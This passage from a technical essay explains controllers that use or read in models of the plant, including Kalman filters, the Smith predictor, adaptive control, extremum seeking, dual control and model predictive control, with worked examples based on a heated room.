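So one can attribute an objective to a controller that stores none. The device doesn't store the number 3.53, only the setpoint, the gain and the balancing setting. If one engineer found the gain by trial and error and another found the same gain by solving the Riccati equation, their controllers would be identical. The same distinction applies in biology. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) mentions the common hypothesis that living systems follow some optimality criterion. A cost that fits an animal's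 movements may describe them well, but the fit alone can't show that the animal represents that cost.

### Explicit models without search

Some controllers use a model at run time but still only evaluate formulas. The best-known example is the Kalman filter, which estimates the state of a plant from noisy measurements and is used in GPS receivers. It moves its current estimate part of the way towards the latest reading and uses a model of the plant to predict the next state. Bernhard and Deschamps call the discrete-time version a "one step predictor".

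Suppose that in the example room the thermometer's errors and the hourly disturbances from draughts and sunshine are both typically about 0.5 degrees. The filter's formula then moves the estimate 58% of the way towards each reading. If the estimate is 20 °C and the thermometer reads 21 °C, the new estimate is 20.6 °C. From this, the filter uses the hourly equation to forecast 17.8 °C for the next hour with the heater off, or 23.2 °C with full heating, so it has an explicit model.

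A filter only estimates, so the usual way to choose the heater setting is to feed the filter's estimate into the linear quadratic formula. According to the separation theorem, this is the best possible controller when the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. The combination has an explicit model and an actuator to command, but it doesn't search. While running, it forecasts the effect of the setting it has chosen and doesn't compare it with forecasts for other settings.

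The Smith predictor, which Otto Smith proposed in the 1950s, uses a model to deal with delays. If heat takes an hour to reach the thermometer, a PID controller keeps adding heat because the reading doesn't yet reflect what it has already added. The Smith predictor simulates the room without the delay and compares its simulated temperature from an hour ago with the present reading. If the simulation gave 18 °C an hour ago and the thermometer reads 17.6 °C now, the model is 0.4 degrees too warm. If the simulation now gives 19.5 °C, the controller subtracts that error and applies an ordinary PI formula to the result, 19.1 °C.

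The anticipator in an old thermostat also compensates for heat that is still on its way, but by a fixed amount. The Smith predictor's correction depends on how much heat the controller has recently supplied, and it can be badly wrong if the predictor's model has the wrong delay.

Missile guidance can work in a similar way, as with the hypothetical missile in *Selection vs Control*. A classic formula, proportional navigation, sets the sideways acceleration to about 3 times the closing speed times the rate at which the direction to the target is turning. If the missile is closing at 500 m/s and the direction turns by 0.01 radians per second, the missile accelerates sideways at 15 m/s². If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and target are on a collision course and the formula gives zero. In a simplified version of the problem, the linear quadratic method also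 gives the factor 3. The formula contains no model, but a missile that adds a Kalman filter to track the target's motion has one, though it still doesn't compare possible flight paths.

### Models that an analyst reads into a controller

The models in the Kalman filter and the Smith predictor are equations inside the device. Some theories attribute models to controllers in a much looser sense. The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed in the 1970s, holds that a controller can fully cancel a certain type of disturbance only if it contains a mechanism that generates the same type of signal. An integrator is enough for a constant disturbance, so control theorists say that a PI controller's integral term models that disturbance. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General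 agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows only that such a regulator acts deterministically. Its "model" could be a policy that takes the same action in every state, like a heater locked at half power.

PID control can similarly be read as active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism infers the causes of its sensations and acts to make them less surprising (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019, *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*). In this reading, the controller's gains encode how noisy its measurements are (Rocandio Moreno, 2021, *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference*). Rocandio Moreno simulated a refrigeration controller that carried out this inference, and it followed setpoint changes well but couldn't recover from a small disturbance to its input. An ordinary PID loop contains only the gains, and the model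 appears only in the analyst's derivation. An engineer who chose the gains by watching for oscillations never estimated the noise.

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals, such as reaching one state and then another. If an agent achieves all goals of up to n steps nearly as often as the best possible policy would, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another can be worked out from its choices. The method is to offer the agent pairs of alternative goals and note which one it pursues. With a perfect agent and goals of up to 51 steps, the error in estimating a transition probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Their theorem assumes a deterministic agent that observes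 everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

The theorem doesn't apply to the controllers in the example room, because they pursue only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that the transition probabilities can't be inferred from the behaviour of an agent that aims only at the next state. For the controller with a gain of 0.5, someone who knew the gain and the cost x² + 3.53w² could work out that full heating is worth 30 K, but not that the time constant is 5 hours, because every time constant leads to the same gain. Even for an agent with many goals, Richens and colleagues claim only that its policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

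## Adaptive control

A fixed formula works well only while the plant stays close to the engineer's model. But heaters wear out, owners insulate their houses, and aircraft climb into thinner air. An adaptive controller can keep up with such changes by adjusting its own parameters. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes it as an ordinary feedback loop with a second loop added to measure how well the feedback is performing and correct the controller's parameters, such as the gain.

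Engineers can also use robust control, in which one fixed controller performs acceptably for a range of plants. Landau and colleagues compared robust and adaptive control on a simulated plant whose natural frequency, the rate at which it tends to oscillate, dropped by 40% partway through the run. An ordinary fixed controller performed much worse after the change. A robust one was slightly slower at first but stayed acceptable. An adaptive one returned to its original performance after a transition period, but a small, fast oscillation remained because its model of the plant was too simple. The oscillation didn't appear when they added adaptation to the robust controller, and they recommend doing a robust design first.

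### Gain scheduling

The simplest way to change a controller's settings is to look them up. In gain scheduling, an engineer works out good settings for various conditions in advance, and the controller uses those that match the conditions it measures. Autopilots on commercial jets, for example, change their settings with speed and altitude.

In the example room, a table could set the bias, the constant part of the heater setting, from the measured outdoor temperature, giving 0.5 at 5 °C and 0.8 at −4 °C. If the heater lost a fifth of its power, the table would still give 0.5 at 5 °C, which would hold the room at only 17 °C. A proportional term with a gain of 0.5 would bring the room back to 19.8 °C, but nothing would correct the table. Landau and colleagues therefore call gain scheduling "open-loop" adaptation.

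A French steel plant has used adaptive control in coating steel strip with zinc. The strip passes through liquid zinc, and jets of air blow off the excess. A gauge can measure the coating only after the strip has cooled, so each correction to the jets shows up after a delay, which is six times as long at 30 metres a minute as at 180. The controller samples less often when the strip moves slowly, so that the delay always lasts the same number of samples and one controller structure works at every speed.

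### Relay auto-tuning

Ziegler and Nichols found the ultimate gain by raising the controller's gain until the loop oscillated steadily. In the 1980s, Åström and Hägglund automated this experiment by making the controller act temporarily as an on-off switch, or relay. Most plants with a lag then oscillate at roughly the same period as in the original method. If the heater swings by d either side of its average setting and the temperature swings by a either side of the setpoint, the ultimate gain is approximately 4d/(πa).

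Suppose heat in the example room takes six minutes to reach the thermometer. Switching the heater fully on below 20 °C and fully off above it makes the reading swing 0.3 degrees either side of 20 °C, with a period of 24 minutes. The formula gives an ultimate gain of 2.1, which is lower than the exact value of 2.6 because the formula treats the oscillation as a pure sine wave. With the estimate of 2.1, the rules for PI control give a gain of 0.96 and an integral time of 20 minutes. The controller then returns to ordinary PI control and keeps these settings until someone starts another test, so it adapts only occasionally.

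### The self-tuning regulator

A self-tuning regulator adapts all the time. It estimates the plant's parameters from data and uses the latest estimates to choose its next command. In the example room, suppose the controller stores the hourly equation but treats the heater coefficient, b, as uncertain:

predicted next T = 0.819 T + 0.906 + b u

It starts with b = 5.44. Every hour, it solves the equation for the heater setting that should bring the room to 20 °C an hour later:

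u = (20 − 0.819 T − 0.906) / b

At 19 °C this gives a setting of 0.65. But the heater has lost a fifth of its power, so the room reaches only 19.29 °C. Without heating, the room would have cooled to 16.46 °C, so the setting of 0.65 added 2.83 degrees, and the controller calculates that b is 2.83/0.65 = 4.35. With this value, the next setting is 0.76, which brings the room from 19.29 °C to 20 °C.

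One reading is enough here because the thermometer is exact and the other two numbers are right. If the thermometer were wrong by 0.3 degrees, the estimate of b would be wrong by 0.46. Controllers therefore usually combine many readings, often by recursive least squares. This method finds the parameters that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors, and it updates them after each reading without storing the old data. For a single unknown coefficient, it has two steps:

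new p = p / (1 + p u²)

new b = b + (new p) × u × (measured T − predicted T)

The number p measures how uncertain the estimate still is. If p starts at 10, the first reading lowers it to 1.91, and b changes by 1.91 × 0.65 × (−0.71) = −0.88, to 4.56. The next reading moves b to 4.45. With several unknown parameters, p becomes a matrix and u becomes a list of measurements. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) gives the general equations.

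| | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| b fixed at 5.44 | 19.29 °C | 19.34 °C | 19.35 °C |
| b from the latest reading alone | 19.29 °C | 20.00 °C | 20.00 °C |
| b by recursive least squares | 19.29 °C | 19.85 °C | 19.93 °C |

As p shrinks, the estimate gets harder to change. After 100 hours at half power, a new reading would move b only 1% of the way to the value it indicates, so the controller would be very slow to detect a failing heater. Engineers often discount older data for this reason. If the weight of old readings falls by 10% every hour, a new reading at half power always moves b at least 10% of the way to the value it indicates.

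This controller has an explicit model, which improves while the controller runs. Adaptation involves a kind of search for parameters that reduce the prediction error. Landau and colleagues describe the adaptation loop only as a search for good controller parameters. A multiple-model adaptive controller compares candidate models directly. It could store three models of the room, with the heater at full, four-fifths and half strength. For the hour above, they predict 20.00, 19.29 and 18.23 °C, so the controller would pick the middle one, which has the smallest prediction error.

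None of these methods searches over action sequences. The controller solves one equation for its command u and never compares heating now with heating later. The goal also stays the same. A person chose 20 °C, and an engineer chose the prediction error as the quantity to reduce. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines agency as authority over parts of the control system at run time. On its five-level scale, changing parameters is level 2 and changing the goal is level 5.

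### Indirect and direct adaptation

The self-tuning regulator above uses indirect adaptation: it estimates the plant and then computes the command from the estimate. Kalman proposed this approach in 1958. That year, Whitaker and colleagues proposed model reference adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own gains without estimating the plant. Work on adaptive control at that time came largely from the need for autopilots that could cope with a wide range of flying conditions.

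The designer supplies a reference model, which specifies how the plant should respond. For the example room, let x be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the outside, so the target r is 15. The reference model could be

dx_m/dt = r − x_m

which closes 63% of the gap to the target in an hour. The control law is u = θx + kr, and with a new heater the gains θ = −0.133 and k = 0.167 make the room follow the reference model exactly. If e is the room's temperature minus the reference model's, the gains change according to

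dθ/dt = −γ e x

dk/dt = −γ e r

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. With the weakened heater and the old gains, the room would settle at 19.29 °C, 0.71 degrees below the reference model. Since e is negative, both gains rise and the heater works harder until the error is gone.

The proof that this works uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can't increase while the system runs. Here it is

V = ½e² + (c/2γ) × [(θ − θ*)² + (k − k*)²]

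where θ* and k* are the gains that would match the reference model and c is the heater's strength, 4.8 for the worn heater. Working out the derivative gives dV/dt = −e². So V falls whenever there is an error, and the error must die out, provided that the heater stays within its limits and nothing else disturbs the room. Whitaker's original method, known as the MIT rule, changed the gains in whatever direction reduced the squared error fastest, and it could make the loop unstable.

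The proof doesn't guarantee that the gains reach the values that match the reference model, because V stops falling once e is zero. If γ is small, the room reaches 20 °C with gains of about −0.129 and 0.171 instead of the matching −0.167 and 0.208. With these gains, the room takes about 1.2 hours to close 63% of the gap after a disturbance, instead of one hour. If someone changed the setpoint, the error would return and the gains would change again.

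A reference model gives the desired behavior of the plant, such as the temperature a room should have in an hour. It isn't an explicit model of the plant, because it can't predict the temperature that running the heating at half power would produce.

Direct and indirect adaptation can sometimes be the same. Landau and colleagues show this by rewriting a simple plant equation so that the unknown parameter is the controller gain. The hourly controller above could store 1/b instead of b and multiply by it. This gain would change from 0.184 to 0.230 after the first reading, and the controller would issue the same commands as it does with b.

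### Search on the plant itself

The methods so far need a target that the controller can measure its distance from, but sometimes the target is unknown. Suppose the heater is a heat pump whose power consumption depends on its fan speed s, in per cent. The controller can measure the power, but it doesn't have the formula, 1,000 + 0.1(s − 60)² watts, or the speed that minimizes it, 60%.

Extremum seeking finds the minimum by slightly varying the input and measuring the effect. At a fan speed of 50%, the controller tries 48% and 52% and measures power of 1,014.4 and 1,006.4 watts. Power falls by 2 watts for each percentage point, so the controller raises the speed. If it measures the slope again at each new speed and moves by twice its size, the speed goes from 50% to 54%, 56.4% and 57.8%.

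In the usual version, the wobble is a small sine wave, and the controller continuously changes s by

ds/dt = −g sin(ωt) × power

where g sets the speed and ω the frequency of the wobble. If the power rises and falls in step with the wobble, the product is positive on average and s falls. If the two are out of step, s rises. At the minimum, the average is zero. The designer needs to know only whether the curve has a minimum or a maximum. According to *Extremum Seeking Control* (Oliveira, 2026), the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed the method for electric railways in 1922, but it had no rigorous proof of stability for general nonlinear systems until Krstić and Wang published one in 2000. Their analysis requires the plant to settle much faster than the controller moves s, and the input ends up near the best value, not exactly on it.

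Online feedback optimization minimizes a cost function using measurements of the plant's actual output, whereas ordinary optimization software uses a model to predict the result of each candidate input. The controller computes the slope of the cost from the measured output and adjusts the input in the direction that lowers the cost. The only model information it needs is the sensitivity, which is how much the settled output changes per unit of input. In the example room, it is 30 degrees.

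Suppose the cost is (T − 20)² + 60u, where 60u is the cost of running the heater at setting u. The slope of the cost with respect to u is 30 × 2(T − 20) + 60, which is zero at 19 °C. Once a day, after the room has settled, the controller could subtract 1/3600 of the slope from the heater setting. The room would go from 20 °C to 19.5, then 19.25, and so on towards 19 °C. It would approach the same temperature even if it were −4 °C outside, because the thermometer registers the effect of the weather. If the heater lost a fifth of its power, the best temperature would be 18.75 °C, but the controller would still stop at 19 °C because it would be using the old sensitivity of 30. The cost would be only 0.2% higher than necessary.

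Dörfler (2024) reports in *Online Feedback Optimization* that a controller using this method, with no weather forecast, cut costs by 32% and comfort-limit violations by 28% compared with thermostat-style threshold control in a simulation of a five-room office building. A Swiss electricity utility runs the method around the clock to manage its grid. To keep the system stable, the algorithm must not react too strongly relative to how quickly the plant settles.

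The homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, ran a much cruder search on the plant. It had four connected units, each with a needle that moved in response to the others. If a needle went too far from the middle, a switch changed that unit's connections to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had filled with random values. The switching continued until one of the 390,625 possible combinations kept all the needles near the middle. A heater controller built this way would draw a new gain at random whenever the room left the range from 18 to 22 °C.

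These devices test options by applying them to the plant, so every test has real effects. The heat pump runs at 48% while the controller measures how much power that takes. Extremum seeking compares measured outcomes, not predicted ones, and the homeostat only checks whether its needles are within limits, so neither searches over action sequences. Online feedback optimization uses an explicit objective function while it runs, but it evaluates the function's slope only at the plant's present state. The designer wrote that function, so the objective isn't learned.

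### Exciting signals and bursting

Adaptation needs informative data, and good control tends to remove them. If a controller holds the example room at 20 °C with the worn heater at 0.625, every hour gives it the same equation:

20 = 20a + c + 0.625b

The true values of a, c and b are 0.819, 0.906 and 4.35, but 0.9, 0 and 3.2 fit just as well. The two sets give different forecasts as soon as the heater setting changes. With the heater off, the first gives 17.3 °C after an hour and the second gives 18 °C. To find all three numbers, the controller needs readings from at least three sufficiently different combinations of temperature and heater setting. The technical condition, called persistent excitation, is that the signals keep varying in enough independent ways over every period of a certain length.

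An estimator may also attribute an error to the wrong part of the plant. In the earlier example, the room reached 19.29 °C because the heater was weak, but it would have reached the same temperature if the heater were fine and the outside temperature had dropped to 1.1 °C. The controller would still have lowered b to 4.35, and its next command would have brought the room to 20.12 °C, which is good control even though the estimate of b was wrong. Annaswamy and Fradkov emphasize that a controller doesn't need to learn the true parameters to follow its target.

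Wrong parameters can cause trouble later, though. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe bursting, in which an adaptive loop runs smoothly for a long time and then suddenly produces large errors. Their example is a plant with the same form as the room's hourly equation. If x is again the temperature above the outside, the controller uses u = −θ₁x + θ₂ × 15 and adapts both gains. In a steady room only the difference between the gains matters, so gains of 0.151 and 0.184 hold 20 °C, and so do 0.334 and 0.368. Small disturbances can therefore make both gains drift upwards together without any visible effect.

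But the gains also determine how an error changes, since each hour it is multiplied by 0.819 − 5.44θ₁. This factor is zero for the first pair of gains and −1 for the second, so with the second pair an error of 0.1 degrees would switch between +0.1 and −0.1 every hour. If θ₁ drifts further, to 0.36, the swings grow by 14% an hour. The oscillation provides the varied data that had been missing, so the estimates improve and the room temperature settles until the gains drift again.

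Disturbances can also push the gains in one direction without limit. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this to windup, because the adaptation law adds up errors much as an integral term does. On a day when full heating can hold the example room at only 17 °C, the gain k in the model reference controller would rise for as long as the cold lasted. The usual remedies keep the gains within fixed bounds or add a term that pulls them back. For indirect adaptation, Landau and colleagues say engineers may have to add a test signal, or stop adapting when the signals aren't varied enough.

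### The sign of the plant's gain

The model reference update also assumes that more heating makes the room warmer. The general rule multiplies both updates by the sign of the plant's gain, which is positive for a heater and negative for a cooler. With the wrong sign, the controller would respond to a room that was too cold by changing its gains in the direction that cooled it further.

Indirect adaptation has a similar problem, because the controller divides by its estimate of b. Suppose the heater runs at 0.05 for an hour and the thermometer reads 0.3 degrees too low. An estimate of b from this reading alone would be 6 too low, −0.56 instead of 5.44. The controller would then treat the heater as a weak cooler and shut it off when the room got cold. The standard stability proofs for these controllers therefore require the designer to know the sign of b and a lower limit on its size.

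*Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts that Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilize every plant of even a simple type without this knowledge. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that one could. In a simple version of his method, x is the error and the control signal is N(k) × x, where k grows at the rate x². The function N alternates between positive and negative values, with ever larger swings. *Funnel control* (2023) gives the example N(k) = k² cos k.

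For the room, let x be the temperature minus 20 °C, with the control signal added to the balancing setting of 0.5. If the room starts 1 degree too cold, N is positive at first, which is wrong for a heater, so the room gets colder. This makes k grow faster, and when k passes 1.57, N becomes negative and the heater starts to correct the error. If the heater had no limits, the error would reach about 2.4 degrees and then disappear, and k would stop at about 2.09. If the heater worked in reverse, the initial direction would be right and k would stop at about 0.6. The controller never stores which kind of heater it has. It finds the right direction by letting the error get worse, which could be unacceptable on a real plant. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) also lists the method's trouble with disturbances as a drawback.

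### Dual control

Most adaptive controllers use their current estimates as if they were certain, an approach called certainty equivalence. In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that the best action under uncertainty should also be cautious when the estimates are poor and should sometimes probe the plant to improve them. He called this dual control.

Caution is easy to calculate for one hour in the example room. Suppose the estimate of b is 5.44 with a typical error of 1.5. To keep the expected squared error after an hour as small as possible, the controller should use

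u = 5.44 × 3.54 / (5.44² + 1.5²) = 0.60

where 3.54 is the number of degrees that the heater needs to add. This is a little less than the 0.65 from certainty equivalence, because the harder the heater works, the more an error in b matters.

Probing has the opposite effect. If the thermometer's errors are typically 0.5 degrees, an hour at 0.60 would reduce the uncertainty in b from 1.5 to 0.72, and an hour at full power would reduce it to 0.47. But full power would probably overshoot to about 21.9 °C. When it is 20 °C outside, the best setting for the next hour is zero, and the controller would learn nothing about its heater. If it expected a cold night, it might do better to run the heater briefly in the afternoon to find out how strong it was.

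Whether information is worth gathering depends on how the controller would use it later. Deciding this requires comparing whole sequences of actions, including the later commands that would follow each possible reading. The exact solution therefore requires planning that ordinary adaptive control leaves out, although a designer could do that planning in advance and store the result as a rule. Landau and colleagues call the exact solutions extremely complicated and impossible to implement except in very simple cases. Annaswamy and Fradkov see the same tension between gathering information and using it in machine learning, where researchers call it exploration and exploitation. They also note that in 1992 Sutton and colleagues described reinforcement learning as direct adaptive optimal control.

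## Model predictive control

Like dual control, model predictive control (MPC) compares sequences of future actions. Ordinary MPC, however, does not account for what the controller would learn from those actions, and it plans as if its model were correct. It compensates for errors by replanning at every step.

### Planning, acting and planning again

At each control interval, the controller goes through the same steps:

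1. It estimates the present state of the plant. In the example room a thermometer reading is enough, but a plant with unmeasured quantities may need a Kalman filter.
2. It predicts what the plant would do under various sequences of commands, up to some time ahead called the horizon.
3. It finds the sequence with the lowest total cost among those that respect the constraints, such as a limit on temperature or on heater power.
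4. It sends the first command of that sequence to the actuator.
5. It discards the rest, takes a new measurement and starts again.

The end of the plan moves forward with the clock, so engineers also call this receding-horizon control.

Suppose the example room is at 19 °C, the heater can only be on or off for a whole hour, and an hour of heating costs 1 unit in each of the next two hours and 3 in the hour after that. The room must be at 18 °C or above at the end of every hour. The controller has eight sequences to choose from, and the hourly equation gives the temperatures:

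| Sequence | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Cost | Keeps to the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 16.5 °C | 14.4 °C | 12.7 °C | 0 | no |
| off, off, on | 16.5 °C | 14.4 °C | 18.1 °C | 3 | no |
| off, on, off | 16.5 °C | 19.8 °C | 17.1 °C | 1 | no |
| off, on, on | 16.5 °C | 19.8 °C | 22.6 °C | 4 | no |
| on, off, off | 21.9 °C | 18.8 °C | 16.3 °C | 1 | no |
| on, off, on | 21.9 °C | 18.8 °C | 21.8 °C | 4 | yes |
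| on, on, off | 21.9 °C | 24.3 °C | 20.8 °C | 2 | yes |
| on, on, on | 21.9 °C | 24.3 °C | 26.2 °C | 5 | yes |

A thermostat that checks the room once an hour and heats below 20 °C would follow the schedule on-off-on, at a cost of 4. The planner picks on-on-off, which costs 2. At the start of the second hour the room is already at 21.9 °C, but the planner heats it anyway because the stored heat will keep the room warm enough through the expensive third hour.

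Replanning matters when the model is wrong. If the heater gives only half its rated heat, the room reaches 19.2 °C after the first hour instead of 21.9 °C, and 19.3 °C after the second. A timer following the original plan would then switch the heater off and let the room cool to 16.7 °C. The planner starts from the measured 19.3 °C, predicts that an hour without heat would take the room below the minimum temperature, and heats despite the high price. Its model still assumes a full-strength heater, because replanning corrects only the starting temperature.

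### Linear and quadratic programs

Each extra step doubles the number of on-off sequences, so a 24-hour plan for the room already has almost 17 million. If the heater can run at any setting from 0 to 1, the number is infinite and listing them is impossible. But the predicted temperatures are then simple sums of the settings. Starting from 19 °C, they are

T₁ = 16.46 + 5.44 u₁

T₂ = 14.38 + 4.45 u₁ + 5.44 u₂

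T₃ = 12.68 + 3.65 u₁ + 4.45 u₂ + 5.44 u₃

With the same prices and floor, the cheapest plan has settings of 0.28, 0.96 and 0 and costs 1.25. The room is at 18.0, 20.9 and 18.0 °C at the end of the three hours, so its temperature reaches the floor twice.

This is a linear program, since the cost and the constraints contain no powers of the settings. To also keep the room near 20 °C, a designer would usually add squared distances from 20 °C to the cost, which makes the problem a quadratic program. Its cost surface is bowl-shaped and, with suitable weights, has a single lowest point, so a solver that improves one candidate plan until no change helps has found the best plan. Most industrial MPC uses linear models and squared costs for this reason.

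The solver has to finish before the next command is due. The online guide *Model Predictive Control* describes a common shortcut of starting from the previous plan, with its first step removed and a guess added at the end. This usually leaves little to improve. A more drastic method makes only one improvement per control interval, giving up exact optimality so that the command always arrives on time.

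Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraints. If the example room starts at 13 °C, even an hour of full heating brings it only to 17.0 °C, so a solver with a strict minimum temperature would return no plan. Designers therefore often "soften" such limits by penalizing violations heavily instead of forbidding them, and the planner then runs the heater at full power. If the penalty grows in proportion to the violation and is steep enough, the planner keeps to the limit whenever it can. If the penalty grows with the square of the violation, a tiny violation adds almost no penalty, so the planner will often allow one in return for cheaper heating.

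### How refineries came to use it

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces a moving-horizon controller to Propoi in 1963. It also quotes a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus that describes measuring the state, computing a plan very quickly, using the first part of the plan and repeating. Industry began using this method in the 1970s, mainly in refineries and power plants.

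The linear quadratic regulator, which aerospace engineers already used, had little impact on refineries. One reason was that the standard theory did not handle constraints, and a refinery unit is often most profitable where several constraints meet. Refinery units also differ from one another and change as catalysts age, so it was hard to justify the cost of deriving a model from physics for each one. Qin and Badgwell think the most important reason may have been cultural, because control engineers in these plants had either never encountered the theory or considered it impractical.

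Engineers at Shell Oil first applied dynamic matrix control, which they had developed, in 1973. Its model was a list of numbers measured in a plant test. For the example room, an engineer would turn the heater from off to full and note that the temperature has risen 5.4 degrees after one hour, 9.9 after two and 13.5 after three. The controller forecasts the temperature by adding up the effects of past and future changes in the heater setting, so it needs no data on the walls or insulation.

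The original dynamic matrix control had no constraints, and the best sequence of commands was the solution to a least-squares problem. Engineers could do the heavy computation in advance and store only the row of numbers needed for the first command. The running controller then forecast the plant's behavior and multiplied the forecast errors by the stored numbers. It used an explicit model but compared no plans, so if controllers are classified by whether they search over action sequences, it belongs with the Kalman filter and the Smith predictor. In 1983 Shell engineers described a version that wrote the limits on inputs and outputs into a quadratic program. The limits that matter vary with the situation, so one stored row was no longer enough, and the controller had to solve the problem while running.

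In 1976, Richalet and colleagues presented a separate French method that already included constraints and computed its commands iteratively. They reported gains of $150,000 a year from one refinery distillation column and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns in a plastics plant. They explained that holding a temperature steadier is worth little in itself, but makes money by letting operators move the setpoint closer to a profitable limit without crossing it.

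In a typical plant, MPC works between other layers of control. For example, one program chooses economic targets for the whole plant every day, another refines them for each unit every hour, the predictive controller moves the unit towards them every minute, and PID loops adjust the valves every second.

Later versions dealt with problems that a textbook formulation leaves out, such as sensor and valve failures that change the set of things to control while the controller runs. Grosdidier and colleagues simulated a refinery unit whose oxygen analyser failed, leaving the controller with two temperatures that responded to its commands in nearly the same way. A supervisory program detected that controlling both was impractical and dropped one according to a preset priority. With the supervisor turned off, the controller made erratic adjustments. Engineers at Shell in France worked on a reactor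 with four beds in series, where a disturbance in the first bed eventually reaches the other three. Older models couldn't predict this because they treated the bed temperatures as independent. The new controller used a Kalman filter to estimate the state of the whole reactor.

### Terminal cost and stability

A planner ignores everything beyond its horizon. With a one-hour horizon, the planner in the example room would heat in the first hour because it had to. In the second hour, with the room at 21.9 °C, it would leave the heater off, since that costs nothing and keeps the room at or above the temperature floor. It would then have to heat at a price of 3, for a total cost of 4, the same as the thermostat's.

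The usual remedy is a terminal cost, a formula that scores the state at the end of the plan according to what is likely to follow. For the second hour, the right terminal cost is 0 if the room ends at 20.9 °C or above and 3 if it ends below, because the room will then need heating in the expensive hour. Leaving the heater off now scores 0 + 3 and heating scores 1 + 0, so the one-hour planner heats. A terminal cost is a value function, like the Px² of the linear quadratic regulator, and if it is exact, the controller only needs to plan one step ahead. Designers normally derive it from the model, but a controller can also learn one from experience, as in reinforcement learning.

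For some plants, a horizon that is too short does more than waste money. Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat, so that any deviation x from the right temperature doubles every minute unless the controller adjusts the cooling:

next x = 2x + u

Suppose also that the cost is x² + 3u² for every minute. A planner that looks one minute ahead minimizes 3u² + (2x + u)². The best command is u = −0.5x, which leaves the next deviation at 1.5x, and the reactor overheats even though every command was optimal for its horizon. Longer horizons do better:

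| Horizon | Command | Deviation a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | −0.50x | 1.50x |
| 2 minutes | −1.14x | 0.86x |
| 3 minutes | −1.45x | 0.55x |
| unlimited | −1.55x | 0.45x |

The Riccati equation for this plant gives a total future cost of 10.3x² for a deviation x over an unlimited horizon. If the one-minute planner uses 10.3 times the square of the next deviation as its terminal cost, it also chooses −1.55x and the reactor is stable.

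That reactor has no limits on its cooling. With limits, the formula 10.3x² is right only near the target, where the simple control law stays within them. Designers therefore often add a terminal constraint, which requires the plan to end in such a region. This makes it possible to prove stability. After the controller carries out the first command, the rest of the old plan plus one step of the simple law forms a new full plan. This plan costs less than the old one, by at least the cost of the step just taken. The new best plan can't cost more than this, so the cost of the best plan keeps falling until the plant reaches its target. That cost is therefore a Lyapunov function, like V in the proof for model reference adaptive control. The argument assumes an accurate model and no disturbances.

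Industry used MPC for years without such a guarantee. According to Qin and Badgwell, a version with constraints and an unlimited horizon came only after academics took up the subject in the 1990s. *Model Predictive Control* says that with a good terminal cost, plans of 5 to 10 steps are often enough, even for plants that take much longer to settle.

### Planning by random sampling

Quadratic programs need linear models and smooth costs. If the model is a neural network, or the cost jumps when a robot's foot touches the ground, a planner can instead draw random sequences of commands, simulate each one and concentrate on the better ones. This method needs only a model it can run forward and a way to score the result.

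The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events, does this in rounds. For the example room, the planner could start with a 50% chance of "on" in each of the three hours and draw 80 sequences. If each of the eight possible sequences comes up ten times, the best 20 are the ten copies of on-on-off and the ten of on-off-on. All 20 have "on" in the first hour, and half have it in each of the other two, so the new chances are 100%, 50% and 50%. In the next 80 draws, on-on-off should come up about 20 times. These are now the best 20, and the chances become 100%, 100% and 0%. When commands can take any value, the planner usually adjusts the mean and spread of a bell curve for each step instead.

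Model predictive path integral control gives every sampled sequence a weight and averages them. The weight is

e^(−(cost − lowest cost)/λ)

where a smaller λ favours the best sequences more strongly. With λ = 1, the three sequences that keep to the floor, with costs of 2, 4 and 5, get weights of 1, 0.135 and 0.050, and the other five get zero. If the heater can run at intermediate settings, the averaged plan is full power in the first hour, 0.89 in the second and 0.16 in the third. The planner carries out the first step and uses the rest as the centre of its next set of samples. A team at Georgia Tech used the method to drive a small off-road car around a dirt track. The simulations don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run thousands at once.

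Neither method guarantees the best plan. Averaging good plans can produce a bad one. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average may run into it. The cross-entropy method can also settle early on one side and miss a better route on the other. Both methods still clearly meet the criterion of searching over action sequences.

### Storing the answers in a table

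The best plans for the example room can be calculated in advance for every starting temperature by working backwards from the last hour. Without heat, a room at 20.9 °C cools to exactly 18 °C in an hour, so the heater needs to run in the third hour only if the room starts that hour below 20.9 °C. A room that starts the second hour at 24.4 °C cools to 20.9 °C without heat and needs none in the third. If it starts the second hour below 24.4 °C, it is better to heat in that hour at a price of 1 than in the third at a price of 3. One hour of heating is always enough, because even a room at 18 °C warms to 21.1 °C.

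The heater should run in the first hour only if the starting temperature is below 20.9 °C. Above that, waiting costs at most 1 unit, for heating in the second hour, and heating immediately costs at least as much. From 22.0 to 28.7 °C, heating in the first hour costs the same as waiting. The starting temperature must be at least 14.2 °C, or no plan can keep the temperature at or above the floor.

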